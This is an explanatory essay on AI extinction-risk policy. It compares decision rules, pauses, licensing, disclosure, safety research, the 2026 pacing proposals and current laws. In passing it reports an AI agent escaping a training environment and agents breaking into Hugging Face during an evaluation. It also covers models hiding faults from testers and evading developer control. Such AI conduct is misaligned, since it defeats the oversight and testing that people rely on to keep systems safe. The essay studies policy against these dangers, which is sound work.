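Expected value picks the present-harms-first policy. Maximin picks the moratorium, because its score of −440 is the least bad in the high-risk world. Minimax regret picks licensing, which is 50 million lives worse than the moratorium if AI is dangerous and 29.6 million lives worse than present-harms-first if AI is nearly harmless. Each of the other two policies could end up more than 200 million lives worse than the best choice.

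The moratorium also ranks first under maxipok if extinction is the only existential danger, because it leaves the lowest chance of catastrophe at any credence above zero. All three policies exceed Russell's ceiling of one in 100 million a year, since even a 0.005% risk over 20 years is about 250 times that limit.

The maximin result depends on treating each world's average score as an outcome. If officials compare actual outcomes, Bostrom's objection to maximin applies. Extinction is possible under all three policies, so maximin picks the present-harms-first policy, which saves 20 million lives before extinction. Maximin can recommend either the strictest policy or the most relaxed one, depending on how officials describe the same facts.

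Minimax regret has a different weakness. Adding an option that nobody takes can change which policy it selects. Suppose an adviser suggests subsidising a race to build AI as fast as possible. The subsidy would save 400 million lives through faster medical progress, but the extinction risk would be 20% in the high-risk world and 0.01% in the low-risk one. Its largest regret is 760, so the rule rejects it. But every cautious policy now has a much larger regret if AI is nearly harmless. The largest regret rises to about 410 for licensing and 380 for present harms first, so the rule switches from licensing to present harms first.

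Expected value doesn't have this weakness, but it needs a credence. Officials can use thresholds instead of an exact figure, as with the $50 billion licensing law. Among the original three policies, licensing overtakes the present-harms-first policy at a credence of about 9%, and the moratorium overtakes licensing at about 79%. Officials who can't agree whether the credence is 15% or 60% can therefore still agree on licensing. Farber's rule gives the same thresholds for α, because there are only two worlds and every policy does worse in the dangerous one.

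The 1% to 3% range for extinction risk by 2100 can fall on either side of the lower threshold, depending on when the danger comes. If the risk is spread evenly over the rest of the century, the risk over the next 20 years is about 0.3% to 0.8%. In this example, that means a credence of roughly 3% to 8% in the high-risk world, and the "present harms first" policy wins. If nearly all of the danger falls within the next 20 years, the credence is about 10% to 30%, and licensing wins.

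Counting future people changes the result far more. With 10^16 future lives at stake, the moratorium has a higher expected value than licensing if there is at least a one in 1.6 million chance that AI is as dangerous as in the high-risk world. At a credence of 5% in that world, choosing the moratorium for this reason would not be fanatical, because it would lower the overall extinction risk by about one in 670 compared with licensing. At a credence of one in a million, the government would be giving up 190 million lives to lower the risk by only three in 100 million.

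## Whether policies' effects on extinction risk can be known

The comparison between licensing and the moratorium assumed that officials know how much each policy would lower the risk, but nobody has measured this. A better estimate of the total risk wouldn't show which policy is safer. If licensing removes a fifth of the risk and a research programme removes a tenth, licensing is safer whether the total is 0.1% or 10%.

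A policy might also raise the risk. Suppose it has a probability q of working, in which case it lowers the risk by an amount a, and otherwise it raises the risk by b. It lowers the risk on average only if:

q × a > (1 − q) × b

Officials can't learn q, a or b from past extinctions. They have to reason about how the policy would work and look for evidence on the earlier steps, such as whether testers find dangerous faults.

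### A pause or a ban

A pause lowers extinction risk if researchers use the time to make AI safer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go furthest in favoring a pause in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think doom is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence, so restraint by one company or country achieves little if another goes ahead. According to Bostrom, they want an indefinite global treaty against advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They still seem to want superintelligence eventually, and suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help the world build it safely.

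In his 2026 paper, Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. These are the ones that bear most directly on extinction:

- The pause comes too early, people decide it was pointless, and they refuse to pause again when it would help.
- Development continues in secret, in less cooperative countries, or in the military if the rules exempt national security.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances in a sudden jump when the pause ends.
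- The world stays exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could have reduced.
- Regulation produces "safety theater", which adds paperwork and leaves the real danger untouched.

Bostrom gives no probabilities, and guarding against one of these problems can worsen another. Yudkowsky and Soares include algorithms and chips in their proposed ban, which would prevent the sudden jump. But such a broad ban needs strict enforcement, which Bostrom fears could lead to totalitarian control or a ban that never ends. He compares leaders to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water, because they may decide it is too soon whenever the launch date arrives.

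How much this matters depends on the starting risk. If it is 95%, a failed ban can add at most five percentage points. If a successful ban would cut the risk to 60%, the ban is worth trying as long as it has more than a one-in-eight chance of success. If the starting risk is 2%, a failed ban could raise it by much more. Suppose success cut the risk by the same proportion, to about 1.3%, and failure doubled it to 4%. The ban would then need about a 73% chance of success. Because Yudkowsky and Soares think the starting risk is very high, they can accept most of Bostrom's list and still want the ban.

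Bostrom worries least about a pause in which a leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, though current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, but it brings bureaucracy and may move the work into the military. An international prohibition could also cover military projects, but it is more likely to become permanent. He also describes a smaller agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

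There is little evidence about any of these beyond short pauses by companies. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A leading developer can therefore stop for a while, but nobody knows how much safer the pause made OpenAI's models.

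### Licensing with outside testing

Licensing lowers the risk if testers recognise a dangerous system and the regulator keeps it out of use. It could raise the risk by making developers overconfident. Suppose 2% of new systems would cause a catastrophe and testers catch 30% of those. The risk per system falls to 1.4%. But if developers rely on the licence and cut back their own checks, so that 3% of systems are dangerous, the risk after testing is 2.1%, which is higher than the original 2% without tests.

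Testing does reveal dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, although the evaluation itself led to the harm. Nobody knows what share of dangerous systems testers miss. A regulator could estimate it by giving testers systems with planted faults, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one that a capable system is hiding.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports giving government the power to block models. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he prefers this to letting companies judge their own risks. Regulators may also be slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say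 hello to another tree. A licensing rule that takes three years to pass could require tests for the dangers of models no longer in use.

### Transparency and incident reporting

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* argues for disclosure because governments can't respond to a danger unless developers tell them what their systems can do and how they assess the risks. Reporting a near miss lowers extinction risk if somebody fixes the fault before it appears in a more capable system. According to the law firm BCLP, EU rules give companies two days to report that a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

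Disclosure has already changed some people's views on policy. After the Hugging Face break-in became public, Kapoor and Narayanan became more supportive of liability and of research on controlling AI agents. The White House has also taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, which could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI system for an attack by the other.

Disclosure might raise extinction risk by helping companies race. OpenAI recently published a record of how well its models predict text, and Anthropic replied with its own in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Outsiders can use such figures to judge the pace of progress, but each company also learns how far ahead its rival is. Companies may also stop looking for incidents if they expect every report to bring a lawsuit. These dangers seem smaller than the benefit of early warnings.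 The larger weakness is that a report can prevent harm only if someone with the power to act on it does so.

### Public spending on safety research

Research lowers extinction risk if it produces better ways to inspect and control AI, and developers adopt them. But the same research can also make AI more capable or more profitable. Kaplan says the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. A better method for this stage could therefore make models both safer and more capable. Safety researchers helped develop training from human feedback, which OpenAI used to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's release greatly intensified the race among AI developers.

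A government can reduce this side effect by paying for work that companies have less reason to fund, such as tests for deception, but it can't easily tell how much risk the money removes. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, using its models for much of the search. These repairs are useful, but nobody can convert them into a change in extinction risk without knowing how many serious faults remain. This is why Jones could differ from Shulman and Thornley by a factor of about 20 over what a dollar of safety spending achieves.

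### How firm the ranking is

The invented figures below show the opening formula applied to all four policies. Each change is a percentage of the existing risk, so the total risk doesn't affect the policies' ranking.

| Policy | Chance it helps | Fall in risk if it helps | Rise if it backfires | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long international pause | 65% | 40% | 50% | −8.5% |
| Licensing with outside testing | 75% | 15% | 10% | −8.8% |
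| Safety research | 85% | 8% | 5% | −6.1% |
| Incident reporting | 90% | 3% | 2% | −2.5% |

Licensing and the pause have almost the same average effect. If the pause had a 70% chance of helping, its average effect would be −13% and it would rank first. At 60%, the effect would be −4% and it would rank third, behind research. Below about 56%, it would raise the risk on average. Officials cannot determine from the evidence now available whether the chance is 60% or 70%, so nobody knows where a long pause belongs in a ranking by extinction risk.

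Officials can be more confident that reporting and well-chosen research would reduce extinction risk than that a pause would, although the effects are probably smaller. They can also adopt more than one policy. Reports and outside tests would help them decide whether and when to pause, which matters because much of Bostrom's list concerns badly timed or badly designed pauses.

### The pacing proposals of November 2026

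On 30 November 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies published proposals that combine several of these policies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to thinking of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first, and asks instead for a law with five parts:

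1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model (one of the most capable) or use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block both training and release.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
4. Companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
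5. The government blocks models that reach certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

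Lifland has modelled how much time these measures would gain. A 60- to 90-day wait on every model improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week training delay would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. All of these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

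Suppose the total risk is 2% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. A two-month delay then lowers the risk by about 0.035 percentage points, which saves an expected 2.9 million people now alive, but more than 98% of the original risk remains. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed because China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

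Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin reports that a company would have to show it has enough safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. To measure progress, they suggest *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options.

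Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likes this measure for research but sees problems with using it as a limit. The measure misses much of what makes a model capable, companies can game it, and limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which it doesn't record. If Russell is right that reinforcement learning produces systems that pursue an objective relentlessly, the limit could increase the danger it is meant to contain. Nobody knows at what perplexity people would lose control. Altman and Brockman also don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it, so nobody can estimate how much their proposal would reduce extinction risk.

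### Are the companies writing rules for themselves?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). *Regulatory capture* means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Amodei (2026) had acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that Anthropic's campaigning for regulation drew this accusation. Established companies can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than newcomers, and a waiting period could help the leading companies stay ahead. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement, as Parekh notes. Investors evidently didn't expect the plan to ruin the company, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of anything more.

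Some details of the plan don't fit the accusation well. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small company would be exempt until it had nearly caught up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that complying with the law shouldn't protect a company from liability. A company seeking protection would normally want the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on both but thinks Anthropic's idea of good safety practice is "still woefully inadequate".

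A self-interested proposal can still lower extinction risk. Regulatory capture becomes dangerous when companies choose the limits, because each has a reason to set them just above its next product. A government can adopt the useful parts of these proposals and have people with no stake in the result set and check the limits. There is little sign of agreement so far, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic.

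### Laws that start at 50 deaths

Existing laws do not rely on estimates of extinction risk. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the incidents it covers include a model helping with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evading its developer's control. The law excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

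The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, counting later modifications, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the bill's summary on CalMatters. These are duties to disclose, so a company could publish an assessment that describes a serious danger and still comply.

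The EU regulates general-purpose models that carry *systemic risk*, which means risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its training threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, and the accompanying safety code was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered (*AI Act Documents*). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists a better-functioning internal market among its main objectives, so it isn't designed specifically to prevent human extinction. But companies that follow it must always assess four dangers: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a company has to keep adding safeguards until it finds the risk from each acceptable.

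The world's population is 164 million times the lower threshold of 50 deaths. Whether that threshold can stand in for extinction depends on whether small and total disasters have the same causes. Phillips-Robins thinks that policies against catastrophe will generally guard against extinction too. That is plausible for an AI system that evades its developer, since it would have to do so whether it then killed 60 people or everyone. It is less plausible for a gradual handover of decisions to AI, which could happen without any single incident. California's exclusion for federal activity could also cover a military system.

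The substitute can fail badly when officials use it to compare policies. Suppose that without a new policy, ten AI incidents would each kill 100 people in the next decade. A filter on hacking requests would prevent nine of them and have no effect on extinction risk. Closer monitoring of AI agents would prevent only one but also lower extinction risk from 0.2% to 0.1%.

| Measure | Lives saved from incidents | Expected lives saved from extinction |
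|---|---|---|
| Filter | 900 | 0 |
| Monitoring | 100 | 8.2 million |

An agency that counted incidents would choose the filter. The thresholds in these laws are more useful for deciding which companies to watch and what they must report.

Legal wording can also unintentionally exclude extinction risk. The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts California's SB 53, which covers any "foreseeable and material" risk, with the bill for New York's RAISE Act, under which harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. A 2% risk of extinction is foreseeable and material, but extinction would not be "probable" in the ordinary sense, so California's wording is much better for dangers of this kind.

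### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics worry that a focus on extinction distracts people from discrimination, fraud and other harms that AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, then ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

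People were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them worry more about catastrophe but didn't reduce their considerable worry about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which the public has a fixed amount of concern to divide.

A survey that shows people a few headlines can't settle how concern about extinction affects budgets and legislation. An agency can't assign the same inspector to two problems at once, even if people can worry more about both. Legislators also have limited time, and lobbyists influence them in ways the survey doesn't reproduce. Fear of extinction could instead bring more resources to other problems, if it persuades a legislature to create an AI agency that then investigates fraud. To find out, researchers would have to track spending, staff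 and bills in several places before and after extinction became a prominent concern.

Early drafts of the EU code listed infringements of fundamental rights among the systemic risks, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, but the final list of four leaves them out. CSET notes that companies are still expected to look for other risks to fundamental rights, so the subject was given less priority but not dropped. Concern about extinction may have been the reason, but this history doesn't show that it was, and companies might have opposed the longer list anyway.

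### Policies that serve both aims

Much of the conflict disappears once officials look at particular policies.

| Policy | Extinction risk | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Lower, if someone acts on the reports | Lower |
| Liability for AI companies | Lower only if care about smaller accidents also prevents larger ones | Lower |
| Protecting models from theft | Lower | Lower, because criminals want the models too |
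| Waiting before AI improves AI | Slightly lower | Little effect |
| Limits on open-weight models | Lower if misused or runaway copies are the main danger | Mixed |
| One project for all advanced AI | Lower if racing is the main danger | Higher if the project abuses its power |

The first three deserve support even from people who disagree about almost everything else in this dispute. A government that has neglected them can do better on both counts without ranking one above the other.

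One reason to limit open-weight models is that anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safeguards. But limits would also make it harder for small companies and poorer countries to use AI without depending on a few suppliers, and for outside researchers to look for bias. Delaying release is a partial compromise. If a new model is good at finding software flaws, hospitals and banks could use it for six months to repair their systems before criminals can download it. A delay achieves much less if the model can help design a weapon against which there is no defence.

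Concentrated control poses a similar problem, because the institution that prevents a race could also dominate everyone else. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* lists preventing a concentration of power among the benefits of competition, and also asks competitors to accept common limits. Those aims are compatible, because a government can impose the same limits on several companies, with evaluators inside each, without merging them into one project. If the government concludes that only a single project can prevent extinction, it has to decide how much risk of permanent domination to accept.
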